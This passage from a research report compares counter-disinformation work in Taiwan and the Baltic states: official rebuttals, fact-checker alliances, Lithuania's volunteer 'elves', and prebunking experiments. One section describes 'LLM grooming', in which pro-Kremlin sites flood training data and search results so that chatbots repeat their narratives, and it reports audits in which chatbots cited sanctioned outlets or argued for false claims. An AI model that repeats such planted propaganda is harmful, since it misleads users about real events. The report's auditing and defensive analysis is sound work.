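Research on the humour does not fill this gap. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Chiang studied how people reacted to ministries' memes on Facebook and concluded that memes can improve perceptions of the government. But likes and comments are only a form of engagement, and people who follow a ministry's page may already trust it. Yi-Chieh Jessica Lin analysed the government's use of humour during the pandemic as a communication strategy, but did not test its effect on belief. Yu notes that the memes won public acceptance and international acclaim while false stories about vaccines remained widespread, so their popularity is not proof that they worked.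 Yu also calls for transparent ways of evaluating work against foreign information operations, inside and outside government.

Tang has cited other successes. In August 2022, attackers disrupted government websites during Chinese military drills, and rumours spread that they had broken into official systems. Tang publicly invited people to attack the new digital ministry's website, and says in a transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs that the rumours died down "within a couple of days". They might have died down anyway, as many rumours do.

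Surveys provide more information about fact-checkers than about ministries. Hung and colleagues found that 61% of Taiwanese considered independent fact-checking groups credible, although the figure was 74% in the online half of the survey and only 49% in the telephone half. More than half of respondents had not used such a group in the past year. The survey's summary gives no figure for trust in official rebuttals. About 70% thought that the government and technology companies should restrict false information even if this limited free speech somewhat. *【2023假訊息年度大調查】對假訊息「病識感」提高* (陳, 2023) reports that a follow-up survey put that share at over 60%. People who want the government to act against false information may still distrust what it says about itself.

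A ministry could test a rebuttal at modest cost by advertising it in randomly chosen towns, then asking people there and in other towns whether they believed the rumour and what they had bought. This would be better evidence than a count of pictures, even if some word of the rebuttal spread between towns.

### When the government is a party to the dispute

A ministry often knows more about a rumour than anyone else, but it may also have something to hide. If a rumour accuses the government of mismanaging the ports, a denial from the transport ministry is self-defence. Many Taiwanese are already suspicious of politicians. Hung and colleagues found that 66% thought politicians produced false information often or daily, while 55% thought foreign forces did.

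The same staff also promote the government's policies. In 2020 the government decided to allow imports of pork containing traces of ractopamine, an additive in animal feed, and the opposition Kuomintang organised a referendum to oppose the decision. Lo told Kao that the Executive Yuan had coordinated agencies' messages on the decision in advance through the spokesperson network. Readers could therefore get both corrections of false claims and arguments for a contested policy from the same people.

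The government that issues the rebuttals can also punish people for spreading rumours. In a March 2020 note on pandemic rumours, it told people to treat the epidemic command centre's statements as authoritative and warned that passing on unverified information could be illegal. The disease-control agency, which was supposed to confirm whether rumours were true, also referred cases to the police.

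The Kuomintang has complained about these wider powers. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, it warned that the government could use the Anti-Infiltration Act, a 2019 law against foreign-backed interference in politics, for partisan purposes. It also alleged political prejudice in the refusal to renew the licence of CTi News, a pro-China television channel. Kao notes that many civic groups rejected that charge, and that the channel had broken media rules 25 times since 2014.

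Criticism of the government can be hard to separate from rumour. In a video from November 2018, a professor accused the ruling party of planning to destroy the National Palace Museum, after the museum's director had described plans to transform it. The video led to a case under Taiwan's law against rumours, and the Control Yuan examined that case. A ministry can correct a wrong date or budget figure, but whether a reform amounts to destruction is a political judgement.

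The government's answer is that independent courts have the final say, as Tan Tsung-pao, an Executive Yuan official, wrote in 2019. Courts have been cautious. Kao reports that in 2020 they found only 21% of cases brought under the main rumour law punishable. The Investigation Bureau closed 5,156 of the 5,168 reports it received from the disease-control agency, and the Control Yuan criticised the agency for passing them on without properly checking them itself. Court review limits punishment, but it doesn't cover the memes that ministries publish.

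Tang replies that the state has no special privilege, because anyone else can answer within an hour and earn the same legitimacy. Outsiders do have the same right to speak, but few have a ministry's data or paid staff. Tang also concedes that governments sometimes spread false information unintentionally, and that fact-checkers find official statements especially hard to check.

Speed does nothing to solve this problem. RTHK (2023) reported that Hong Kong's police commissioner, Raymond Siu, said his force must clear up fake news about itself within two hours. A quick rebuttal deserves more trust where journalists, opposition politicians and independent fact-checkers can safely contradict it.

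### The fact-checkers' emergency drill

Taiwan's fact-checkers have their own emergency procedure. In October 2024 the Taiwan FactCheck Center started an alliance that now also includes MyGoPen and Cofacts. A disaster, military conflict or public health crisis can activate it if harmful false stories spread widely and the public urgently needs information. The members then divide the monitoring and checking so they do not all investigate the same claim. Partners such as public broadcasters, the national news agency, community universities and a migrants' group help distribute the results.

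The alliance held its first joint exercise from 10 to 13 February 2026, shortly after Taiwan announced its first death from hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. Ho and Chen report in *When Rumors Spread Before the Holidays* that members monitored nearly 20 rumours and published seven fact-checks. The virus did not meet the alliance's threshold for an emergency, but the exercise used rumours that were actually circulating, so members had to work with incomplete and changing information.

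According to one rumour, half the rats in Taipei's Da'an District carried the virus. Health officials had found it in two of four rats caught near a confirmed case, too small a sample to support a claim about the whole district. According to another rumour, the virus killed 80% to 90% of those infected, but the main strain in Taiwan kills an estimated 1% to 2%.

One claim was that Taipei's current and former mayors had caused the problem by cutting the rodent-control budget. The alliance found that both had increased it. This was the most useful test for a country with elections coming, because an independent group can clear a politician more convincingly than the politician's own office can. City hall could have published the same figures, but the current mayor had an obvious interest in them.

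Independent fact-checkers can question a ministry's conclusion, but they still need official data because they often cannot collect the facts again themselves. The alliance relied on the health authorities' rat tests and the city's budgets, and it would have had little to work with if officials had withheld or falsified them.

Seven fact-checks in four days is also far slower than one reply an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because fact-checkers have to gather evidence that a ministry may already hold, and some of the seven needed careful wording. For example, a recipe for killing rats with instant noodles and cement might work but could also poison pets. The exercise is evidence that the groups can coordinate, but Ho and Chen do not report how long each check took or how many people read it, so it is not evidence that the groups can stop a rumour.

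### Speed against AI

Official rebuttals cope better than Cofacts with a rumour that AI has reworded many times, because nobody has to match each version to an answer. To rebut a rumour that the ports are closed, the transport ministry only has to announce that they are open and show the day's arrivals. Everyone who sees the announcement can apply it to whichever version they heard, so one reply can answer 1,000 wordings.

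That advantage disappears when the claims differ, as those about toilet paper and nappies did. A ministry could use AI to draft 50 replies in an afternoon, but officials would still have to establish the facts for each, and few people would read 50 government memes. The education ministry's advice to make one point at a time is hard to follow when an attacker is making dozens of different claims.

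Fake accounts can also shorten the time available for a rebuttal. In the earlier example, the rumour started with 100 readers and doubled every half hour. If an attacker instead used fake accounts to reach 10,000 people at noon, the rumour would have 40,000 readers by one o'clock. That is a head start of about three hours and twenty minutes, longer than the ministry's two-hour window. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, Tang worries about this kind of deception, in which one person purports to be 10,000 people.

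Private messages are even harder to rebut, because officials learn about them only if a recipient reports them, and a public reply could spread the claim further. Suppose a conscript's mother receives a message saying that her son's unit is about to move to an island near the Chinese coast. The defence ministry may be unable to deny it without revealing where the unit is. If a chatbot has spent a week persuading her that the army will abandon him, officials will not be able to rebut its arguments with a joke and a 200-character caption.

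Many operations do not depend on a claim that a ministry could disprove. Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, told Melbourne Asia Review that fact-checking is limited because it comes after disinformation has spread. He wants long-term communication to counter broader narratives such as "democracy is chaos". This is closer to ordinary political persuasion than to rebuttal, and it again raises the problem of a government arguing in its own interest.

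Attackers can also imitate the rebuttals. Investigators told the Control Yuan that during the pandemic, foreign operators had edited official corrections into fake ones to make people mistake true government statements for rumours. *Taiwan warns against fake coronavirus news from China* (Strong, 2020) reports that officials warned in February 2020 that Chinese internet users could copy Taiwanese government documents and replace the words. AI makes such forgeries easier, and the rebuttals' format of a short text with two cheerful pictures is simple to copy. People can check a suspicious reply on the ministry's website, unless an attack has taken the site down. According to Tang, attacks have cut off the defence ministry's or presidential office's website for a couple of hours, which is as long as a reply is supposed to take.

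The government has the least time to rebut a deepfake released just before voting ends. Taiwan's polling stations close at four in the afternoon. If a video of a candidate announcing her withdrawal appears at three, a reply two hours later is too late, and even one within 30 minutes will miss many people who are about to vote. The candidate could respond faster than a ministry, but voters would then have to decide which of two videos was real.

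A supposed secret recording of a candidate would be harder to disprove than a false report that she had withdrawn, because she can't show that she never said something in private. Yu found that unverified audio and crudely edited videos had more impact than deepfakes in Taiwan's 2024 elections. Courts would also be too slow. A bill that failed in 2019 would have given them three days to rule on a misleading campaign advertisement.

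Officials can prepare for some last-minute lies by publishing the relevant facts in advance. Tang describes giving fact-checkers details of how Taiwan prints its ballots, which is the job of cities and counties rather than the central election commission. A fact-checker who already has that information can answer a false story about the commission's printers in minutes. Officials cannot prepare in this way for a scandal that an attacker has not yet invented.

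## Lithuania's volunteer "elves" and the Baltic monitoring network

Since 2014, volunteers in Lithuania who call themselves elves have watched for rumours so that ministries can rebut them. They read comment sections, Facebook groups and Russian-language news, look for accounts that seem to work for the Kremlin, and pass what they find to analysts, journalists and officials.

### From comment sections to 13 countries

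The movement began in 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. *The Role of Cyber "Elves" Against Russian Information Operations* (Klečková, 2022) traces it to fewer than 20 Lithuanians. Their leader, known by the pseudonym Hawk, told CyberScoop that it started with three friends answering Russian disinformation under newspaper articles. Hype&Hyper's *How Lithuanian elves fight Russian disinformation trolls* puts the first group at forty. All three numbers could be right if they refer to different months of that year.

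The founders soon began to coordinate through a secret Facebook group they set up, disguised as one about Yorkshire terriers, where members could post links to false stories or hostile comments for everyone to report together. They also found that some Facebook groups on fitness and meditation were spreading pro-Kremlin propaganda. People join such groups for things like diet tips, see occasional political posts, and eventually assume that most people hold those views.

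Estonians and Latvians formed their own groups, and others followed in countries including Finland, Ukraine, Czechia and Slovakia. By 2021 the elves had chapters in 13 countries. Since 2018 the Lithuanians have also run an Elves Academy, a winter course in Vilnius for about 100 volunteers at a time. The volunteers pay their own way and learn to recognise fake accounts, investigate people through public records and protect their own computers.

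Nobody knows how many elves there are. Klečková gives about 4,000 across all 13 countries in 2021, while Truthmeter's *Fighting Russian Trolls* gives about 4,000 in Lithuania alone. Far fewer work with Debunk.org, the Vilnius think tank that processes much of what the volunteers find. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* mentions 50 vetted elves there in about 2020, and *Disinformation Landscape in Lithuania* (Mays, 2023) mentions more than 200 active volunteers. Elves sign no contract and have no official status, so the larger figures probably include anyone who ever joined a group or reported a post. The figures of 50 and 200 are more useful for judging how much the elves could handle in a week of heavy disinformation.

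### What the volunteers do

Klečková found that most elves in Lithuania, Czechia and Slovakia gather information. They follow known pro-Kremlin figures, record new stories and join closed Facebook groups under false identities to read what the members are planning. Elves rarely argue with trolls. One former Russian troll described being paid to write about 135 comments a day, and volunteers with jobs cannot keep up with that.

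A smaller group makes jokes and memes, and Klečková reports that these posts can reach hundreds of thousands of people. Some chapters also have lawyers, who bring cases over threats, hate speech or serious hoaxes, more to deter others than to win. They usually target the owners of disinformation sites, or politicians who repeat the material, because anonymous trolls are hard to sue.

Czech elves have found a partial way to monitor private messages. Pro-Kremlin stories circulate among older Czechs in chain emails, which outsiders cannot see. The elves have collected thousands of these emails in a database, and they add hundreds more every month and look for new themes. Like Cofacts in Taiwan, they depend on recipients to share the messages.

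### From a suspicious article to a published answer

*Lithuania* (Gerdziunas, 2018) describes how the Lithuanian system worked when the country's main newsrooms joined it. The platform, called Demaskuok ("debunk" in Lithuanian), scanned about 10,000 articles from Russian and Lithuanian media and flagged those containing certain keywords. Volunteer elves then read the flagged articles and rated how dangerous each one was, which saved journalists from reading many ordinary news stories that happened to mention NATO. The elves could also add what they knew about a subject, such as technology or local politics, and their votes helped to rank the articles.

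Journalists checked the most serious items and published their findings. Delfi, the country's largest news site, has a small fact-checking team called the Lie Detector (de Silva, 2025, *Inside Lithuania's digital frontline*). It publishes in Lithuanian, Russian and Polish, among other languages, and sorts claims into categories from "truth" to "lie". It does not check opinion pieces or predictions, so it would not rate a column arguing that NATO will abandon Lithuania.

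The armed forces' strategic communication staff contributed their knowledge of hostile media. Ministries and the police respond to stories that concern them. The government has since set up a National Crisis Management Centre, whose staff watch around the clock for threats to national security, including disinformation.

According to Debunk.org's entry in the Civic Tech Guide, its software identifies disinformation within two minutes. Debunk.org's director, Viktoras Daukšas, told Gerdziunas that the fastest time from spotting a false story to debunking it was two hours. Taiwan's ministries have the same deadline, but Daukšas was describing the best case rather than the average.

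Volunteers and the state work more closely together in Lithuania than in Taiwan. Some elves belong to the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a paramilitary force jointly controlled by the defence ministry and civilian leaders, and the union was a partner in the platform. Daukšas saw no problem with this, because the military shares expertise that volunteers and journalists lack. Since most Lithuanians agree about Russia, these ties may reduce trust in the elves only slightly, but they would reduce it more among Lithuanians who already suspect that the army decides what counts as disinformation.

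### Estonia and Latvia

Estonia and Latvia also have elves, but the work of their regulators is better documented. All three Baltic states apply the Digital Services Act, the European Union law that requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Estonia's consumer protection authority enforces it there. Its staff monitor platforms themselves and order them to remove material, according to BECID (2025), a Baltic research centre on disinformation. They took three months to get Telegram to block 14 Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Latvia's consumer authority works with 12 other agencies and issued 288 takedown orders in 2025, mostly about illegal gambling and advertising.

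Estonian activists also tend to focus first on the audience. Dmitri Teperik, then head of a security think tank in Tallinn, told Brezar (*Ukraine war*) that Lithuania's elves might be more interested in the sources of disinformation, while Estonians try to understand and approach people who are "informationally vulnerable". He meant people whose media habits differ from the mainstream, such as some Russian speakers and, during the pandemic, opponents of vaccination.

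An elf who exposes a fake account in Lithuanian does not help someone who watches Russian television. The Atlantic Council's research lab, DFRLab, found that before Estonia's municipal elections in October 2025, a pro-Kremlin campaign used the country's Russian-language media to spread invented figures for Europe's economic losses. In 2018, Demaskuok's organisers said they reached 90% of Lithuania's population. Even if that was accurate, the remaining 10% may have included many of the people whom Russian propaganda reaches most easily.

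### The false rape story of February 2017

On the evening of 14 February 2017, the office of Viktoras Pranckietis, speaker of the Lithuanian parliament, received an email claiming that German-speaking men had surrounded and raped a 15-year-old girl from a foster home in Jonava, a town near a German army barracks (MTV Lebanon, *Lithuania looking for source of false accusation of rape by German troops*). German soldiers had just arrived to lead a new NATO force in Lithuania. Several Lithuanian newsrooms also received the story.

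The senders also forged images that made it look as though Lithuanian news sites had already reported the rape, and they set up a blog that carried the story. The plot resembled a case from Germany a year earlier, when Russian media spread a false report that migrants had raped a 13-year-old Russian-German girl called Lisa. Hundreds of people protested, and Russia's foreign minister took up her case.

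This time nothing similar happened. By Thursday 16 February, Lithuanian authorities had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them, DW reported. The same day, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, praised Lithuanian media for not spreading the story. By Friday, police had established that it was false and were looking for the sender, according to DW's *Lithuania investigates fake German rape story* (2017). Officials therefore responded publicly within about two days, though none of these reports gives the hour of the first denial.

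The story seems to have spread very little, though the evidence for this comes from officials' statements. Vytautas Bakas, who chaired the parliament's security committee, said it had attracted little public attention and that people could already recognise such attacks. Nobody published figures on how many people read the blog or saw the forged images.

The elves do not appear in any of these accounts. In *Lithuania pushes back on fake news* (Schultz, 2017), a defence ministry spokeswoman said that a warning had gone quickly through the armed forces, the police, government institutions and NATO. Editors held back a story they could not confirm. It also helped that the senders wrote directly to the speaker of parliament, who could have the police check a crime in a named town. An attacker who had started in a few dozen Facebook groups would have given officials less time. The case is good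 evidence that prepared officials and careful editors help, but not that the volunteers do, although it is often told as a success of Lithuania's defences in general.

NATO diplomats told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that Russia was probably responsible. Lithuanian prosecutors said only that the email came from outside the European Union.

Six weeks later someone tried again. On 28 March, members of the security committee received an email quoting a blog post that called the German commander, Lieutenant Colonel Christoph Huber, a Russian agent. The Lithuania Tribune's *Another information attack against NATO troops in Lithuania* describes the post's evidence, photographs supposedly showing Huber in Moscow. One was a picture of the French astronaut Thomas Pesquet with Huber's face pasted on, and anyone could find the original with a quick search. The sender had written only one sentence of their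 own, in bad Lithuanian. Still, the post appeared the same day in military forums, in Russian translation and in Facebook groups, including some for buying and selling. Evidently, even a clumsy fake can spread if ordinary users see it before an official does.

### What the evidence shows

No independent evaluation of the elves' effect on beliefs or behaviour has turned up. The available evidence consists of activity counts and participants' accounts. Klečková's study is the best description of the movement because she spent more than a year interviewing elves and working with their data, but she did not measure whether their work led anyone to believe less propaganda. Zelenkauskaite's *Bots, Trolls, Elves, and the Information War in Lithuania* deals with theory and practical problems.

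The published numbers all measure activity or reach rather than effect. CyberScoop credits the elves with cataloguing and working to disrupt thousands of Russian operations, but doesn't say how many of those operations failed. The 90% figure for Demaskuok is probably the combined audience of its partner newsrooms, which would include people who read only the football results on Delfi and have never read a correction.

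The elves' campaign with the clearest result failed. In 2019 Apple, under pressure from the Kremlin, began to show Crimea as part of Russia in its maps app. Baltic elves and their Ukrainian partners organised social media protests that drew worldwide criticism of the company, but Apple did not reverse its decision.

Elves often can't tell whether their work helps. One told Klečková that "it feels like playing tennis against the wall", and she found that motivation falls over time. Most of the work is monotonous, and volunteers seldom see what becomes of their reports.

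Lithuanians seem alert to propaganda. In a survey that Schultz cites, 68% agreed that information attacks threatened national security. But after half a century of Soviet rule, most Lithuanian families already distrusted Moscow without the volunteers' help. Worrying about propaganda also doesn't prove that people can recognise it.

Debunk.org could run a fair test without much extra work. Each week it could send newsrooms a random half of the flagged articles that volunteers rated as moderately dangerous. Researchers would compare how far the two halves spread and ask a sample of readers what they believed. Leaving out the most dangerous stories would avoid most of the ethical problem, but the result might not apply to those stories.

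Elves also do less good by exposing fake accounts when real people make the same claims. *Disinformation in Lithuania's political landscape* (Rimaitis, 2025) reports that presidential candidates now attack support for Ukraine and spread conspiracy theories about Lithuanian history, and that these claims are repeated in parliament.

### Anonymous accusers

Most elves hide their names to avoid retaliation. After the Finnish journalist Jessikka Aro exposed a Russian troll factory, trolls sent her rape and death threats, and one contacted her pretending to be her dead father. In Czechia and Slovakia, where many politicians have sided with Russia, elves also fear for their jobs. But people wrongly accused by an anonymous volunteer do not know whom to complain to, and outsiders have no record of how often the elves make mistakes.

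The volunteers probably misidentify some accounts, because an angry pensioner and a paid troll can post the same sentence about NATO. VOA describes an early elf who exposed accounts that the volunteers "believe" spread Russian propaganda, and they often can't prove it. Lithuanians use the insult *vatnikas* for anyone they consider pro-Russian. In 2016 a supermarket chain asked the police to find out whether the Kremlin was behind a boycott over high prices.

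In the worst example Gerdziunas gives, the Demaskuok platform labelled material about Lithuanian complicity in the Holocaust as disinformation and dismissed it as false, although Lithuanian collaborators did take part in killing the country's Jews. Russia does exploit this subject to portray the Baltic states as fascist, which is probably why reviewers were suspicious. A system that looks for stories useful to Moscow can reject some that are true. Ričardas Savukynas, a prominent elf, argues that Lithuanians have to discuss the country's problems openly because the Kremlin will do so if they don't. He also says that political debate is not the elves' business, but volunteers still have to judge whether each post is debate or propaganda.

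Organised reporting has a similar drawback. Hawk says that elves report trolls in large numbers to get them removed. Trolls have used the same tactic against journalists and activists. If a platform removes whatever enough people report, it will remove honest accounts too, but if it ignores mass reports, the elves' method won't work.

In January 2022 Klečková wrote that the elves' work was strictly legal and that they firmly rejected hacking. Weeks later, after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lithuanian elves joined denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops working. Brezar reports that the elves and others, including the hacker group Anonymous, shut down Russian and Belarusian state, media and bank sites for days. Hawk called this support for "our brothers in Ukraine". Many Lithuanians would sympathise, but such attacks are generally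 illegal, and they allowed Moscow to say truthfully that Western volunteers attack banks. A loose network without contracts or a headquarters also has few ways to stop members who want to go further than the rest.

Infiltrators could do more damage. Ross Burley of the Centre for Information Resilience, a British organisation that works against disinformation, called them the biggest danger to the elves. A Russian agent inside the network could learn volunteers' names, or rate dangerous articles as harmless. Vetting 50 people is manageable, but vetting 4,000 strangers is harder. The Academy also lets some of the 50 meet in person, which a software persona cannot do.

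### Money and platforms since 2025

The elves disagree about money. Some believe that unpaid work is their best argument against paid trolls, while others told Klečková that volunteers "with bare hands" cannot win. Whatever the volunteers decide, Debunk.org needs money for salaries and servers, and attackers regularly target its systems. Daukšas has said that an organisation like his can accept money only from credible and transparent donors, which leaves it with fewer possible sources of funding than a business would have.

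In January 2025, the United States froze its foreign aid. LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster, reported that organisations in Vilnius were cancelling projects and might lose staff. Much of the disruption affected groups that work on Belarus. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Cuts Starve Internet Watchdogs That Fight Disinformation* (2025) reported that monitors of extremism and propaganda around the world were laying people off by February. In the International Center for Journalists' *In Eastern Europe, freeze on US aid leaves door open* (2025), Jakub Kalenský of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats warned that the freeze would make Russia's work easier. It is unclear how much Debunk.org lost, if anything. Unpaid elves can carry on without a grant, but their reports are much less useful if nobody is left to analyse them.

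Monitors also depend on platforms to act. Re:Baltica's *"No Violations Found." Europe's Digital Safety Law Fails When Users Report Content* (November 2025) describes a test by the Latvian think tank Providus. Its researchers posed as ordinary users, filed 21 reports of illegal content with several platforms, and concluded that the law still did not work for user complaints. In the Baltic states, platforms responded almost only to regulators, if at all, which is a problem for volunteers who report content as private citizens.

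Official status makes a big difference. In March 2025 Debunk.org became a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under the Digital Services Act. Its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026) counts 1,468 reports to Meta between April and December, of which 1,465 led to removals. Meta took down 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million advertisements. Debunk.org puts the advertisements' total reach in the European Union at 2.34 billion. This is about five times the EU's population because it counts people again for each advertisement that reached them.

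Most of those reports concerned scams, such as fake doctors, illegal gambling and investment fraud. The law gives a flagger power only over illegal content, and a misleading article about NATO is usually legal. A monitor that needs results to show its donors therefore has a reason to spend more time on fraud and less on propaganda.

Even for clear fraud, Meta took 75.4 hours on average to decide on a report. In one scheme that offered false refunds to victims of earlier scams, individual advertisements often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, so a typical decision would have come days after they ended. Removing the pages behind the advertisements is still worthwhile because it stops the next ones. But at that average speed, Meta's reply to a report of a political rumour in the last two days of a campaign would come after the campaign had ended.

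### Recognising a troll who writes perfect Lithuanian

The elves developed their methods against people and simple programs. Klečková wrote in 2022 that bots were quite easy to spot because they post on a predictable schedule. She considered "cyborgs", accounts that a program and a person run together, harder to detect but expensive to operate. AI makes cyborg accounts cheap to operate. In June 2026, LRT's *MIT profesorė* (2026) reported on a talk in Lithuania by a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said Russian propaganda was moving from troll farms to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

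We found no test of whether elves can recognise AI personas writing in Lithuanian. But we can go through the clues they have relied on and consider which ones an AI persona would still leave.

| Clue | Why it exposed fakes | With an AI persona |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Lithuanian | Foreign operators made mistakes, as in the email about Huber | Mostly gone |
| Regular posting times | Simple bots follow a timetable | Gone if the software imitates sleep and work |
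| Repeated text | Trolls and bots copy and paste | Gone if every post has new wording |
| Stolen photographs | An image search finds the original | Gone if AI invents the face |
| New accounts | Operators register many just before an attack | Remains unless they prepare accounts months ahead |
| Shared links | Many accounts promote the same website | Remains if the operation has a site to promote |

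Lithuanian has fewer than three million speakers in Lithuania, and for years this gave the country some protection because Russia had to find people who could write the language well. AI has largely removed that protection, leaving investigators to rely on evidence about networks rather than individual accounts. Debunk.org already finds scam networks by mapping which accounts promote the same web domains, a method that works even when the grammar is perfect. It fails against personas that only argue and never post links.

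As the obvious signs of a fake account disappear, elves are more likely to accuse real people. Suppose that 10,000 accounts comment on Lithuanian news and 100 of them are fake. If elves recognise 90 of the fakes and wrongly suspect 2% of the 9,900 real users, they accuse 198 real people. If AI makes fakes harder to distinguish, so that elves recognise only 50 and wrongly suspect 5% of real users, they accuse 495 real people, about ten for every fake they recognise. The rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever fakes are a small minority.

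Volunteers could avoid most of this by judging what a post claims instead of guessing who wrote it. They could check the accusation that German soldiers attacked a girl in Jonava, for example, without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it. Judging claims would make the elves more like Cofacts, with the same weaknesses against reworded stories and private conversations.

### Websites written for chatbots

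Some propaganda may not need human readers. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes huge numbers of articles, including some aimed at the Baltic states. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI models, a tactic called "LLM grooming". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, then found leading chatbots repeating the network's stories in 33% of their answers.

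The articles can reach a chatbot through its training data or through web searches it runs while answering. DFRLab published early evidence in April 2026 that Pravda material was in collections of web text of the kind used to train models. Search results are easier to dominate in small languages. If someone asks in Estonian about a minor local politician, there may be so few relevant pages that a network can dominate the results by publishing ten, whereas a question in English about the American president would turn up thousands of other pages. However, a chatbot may also cite a Russian source simply because nobody else has written about the subject.

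Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly cited the Russian state news agency TASS when a reporter from the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* asked it about pro-Kremlin figures in Estonia. In September 2025, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* put four loaded questions to five free chatbots in Latvian and Russian. Four of the five chatbots referred to Kremlin sources. Grok did so most often, and Google's Gemini was the most neutral.

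Larger audits followed in 2026. The Estonian Language Institute put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models. BB.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) reports that all four models from the French company Mistral were prone to use Russian propaganda. The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine and found that the language of the question affected how likely the answer was to contain propaganda, according to Euronews (2026). Lithuanian and Russian speakers could therefore get different accounts of the same events. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that chatbots were still citing at least one outlet under EU sanctions.

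The two most recent results look contradictory. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard had written about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The AI summaries above some search results did worse. But in November, Voruta's *„Debunk.org“: beveik pusė DI pokalbių robotų atsakymų palaiko dezinformacijos naratyvus apie Lietuvą* (2026) reported that nearly half of the chatbot answers in a Debunk.org audit supported disinformation about Lithuania.

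The questions explain much of the difference. Debunk.org asked ten chatbots in Lithuanian to argue for ten false claims and supply sources. That tests whether a propagandist could use a chatbot as a writer, or how it would treat a user who already believes the claim. An ordinary person who asks whether a story is true would probably get a better answer. Debunk.org also counted as failures answers that presented a false claim as one side of a legitimate debate, which is milder than repeating it. The result is still worrying, because trolls can use a chatbot that fails this test to write sourced arguments for lies in good Lithuanian for free.

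Auditing chatbots would suit the elves well, because they can put the same questions to the same chatbots every week. Ten questions to ten chatbots make 100 answers, which 50 volunteers could check in an evening. By asking both neutral and loaded versions of the questions, they could see whether a new batch of propaganda sites had changed the answers. They could then report the sites to the AI companies and ask newsrooms to publish reliable articles on topics where few exist. The elves cannot read other people's conversations, and only the companies know how many Lithuanians ask such questions.

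## Prebunking campaigns in Central Europe, Taiwan and on social media

Volunteers, fact-checkers and ministries mostly start work after a false story has begun to spread, while prebunking tries to prepare people beforehand. Google has paid for the largest campaigns, short video advertisements that have reached tens of millions of Europeans. Researchers have tested prebunking far more thoroughly than they have tested elves or government memes. In most tests, people who watch such a video get better at recognising the trick it explains, but researchers disagree about whether they also get better at telling true from false.

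### How inoculation works

In 1961, McGuire based inoculation theory on an analogy with vaccination, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies, divides a prebunk into three parts in *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*. The first is a warning that somebody may try to manipulate the audience, which gives people a reason to be on guard. The second is a "microdose", a small and harmless example of the manipulation, which gives them something to recognise. The third is a refutation, which gives them an answer.

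*When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes between prebunks that target a claim and those that target a technique. Before a Chinese military drill, Taiwan's transport ministry might prebunk the port rumour as a claim by warning that false reports of closed harbours are likely, showing an invented example, and telling people where to find the day's shipping arrivals. To prebunk the technique, it would explain how some posts frighten readers into acting before they can check, using an example unrelated to ports.

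Prebunking a claim gives people the facts they will need, but a ministry has to guess the lie correctly, and it risks publicising a rumour nobody would otherwise have heard. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes research in which inoculation still fully protected people against climate misinformation they met a week later.

Prebunking a manipulation technique doesn't require predicting the next false claim. A 2010 meta-analysis cited in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* found that inoculation also protects people against arguments it did not mention, an effect known as umbrella protection. Technique videos can also avoid contested subjects, which makes them attractive to technology companies. But a viewer who learns to recognise fearmongering still doesn't know whether a specific claim, such as a report that a port has closed, is true.

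### The YouTube experiments of 2022

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) provide the best-controlled evidence for prebunking videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made five animated videos with Jigsaw, each about 90 seconds long and covering one manipulation technique. The examples were deliberately silly and unpolitical, and some came from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

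In six randomised experiments with 6,464 Americans, half the participants watched one of these videos and the other half watched one about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. On average, five used the technique and five made a similar point without it. The table shows how much better, in standard deviations, viewers of these videos separated the manipulative posts from the neutral ones in the first five experiments.

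| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False choices between two options | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

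Viewers improved most at the skill the video had just taught. The effect on trust was half as large or less, and the effect on sharing was usually even smaller. Participants answered immediately after watching and only said what they would share, so the sharing results don't measure actual behaviour.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements in the United States. About 5.4 million people saw an advertisement begin, and 967,347 watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube invited some of those viewers to name the technique used in a single headline, such as one about a "sick senior" who got "TERRIBLE medical care". The researchers compared 11,432 viewers who answered with 11,200 people of similar age and background who had seen no video. After a median delay of 18.4 hours, the viewers were about 5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, just below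 the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

The field study is more realistic than the laboratory experiments but less well controlled. Viewers could skip the advertisement, and those who kept watching may already have been better at spotting manipulation. Every test headline also contained a manipulation technique, so the study could not show whether viewers had begun to see manipulation in headlines that had none.

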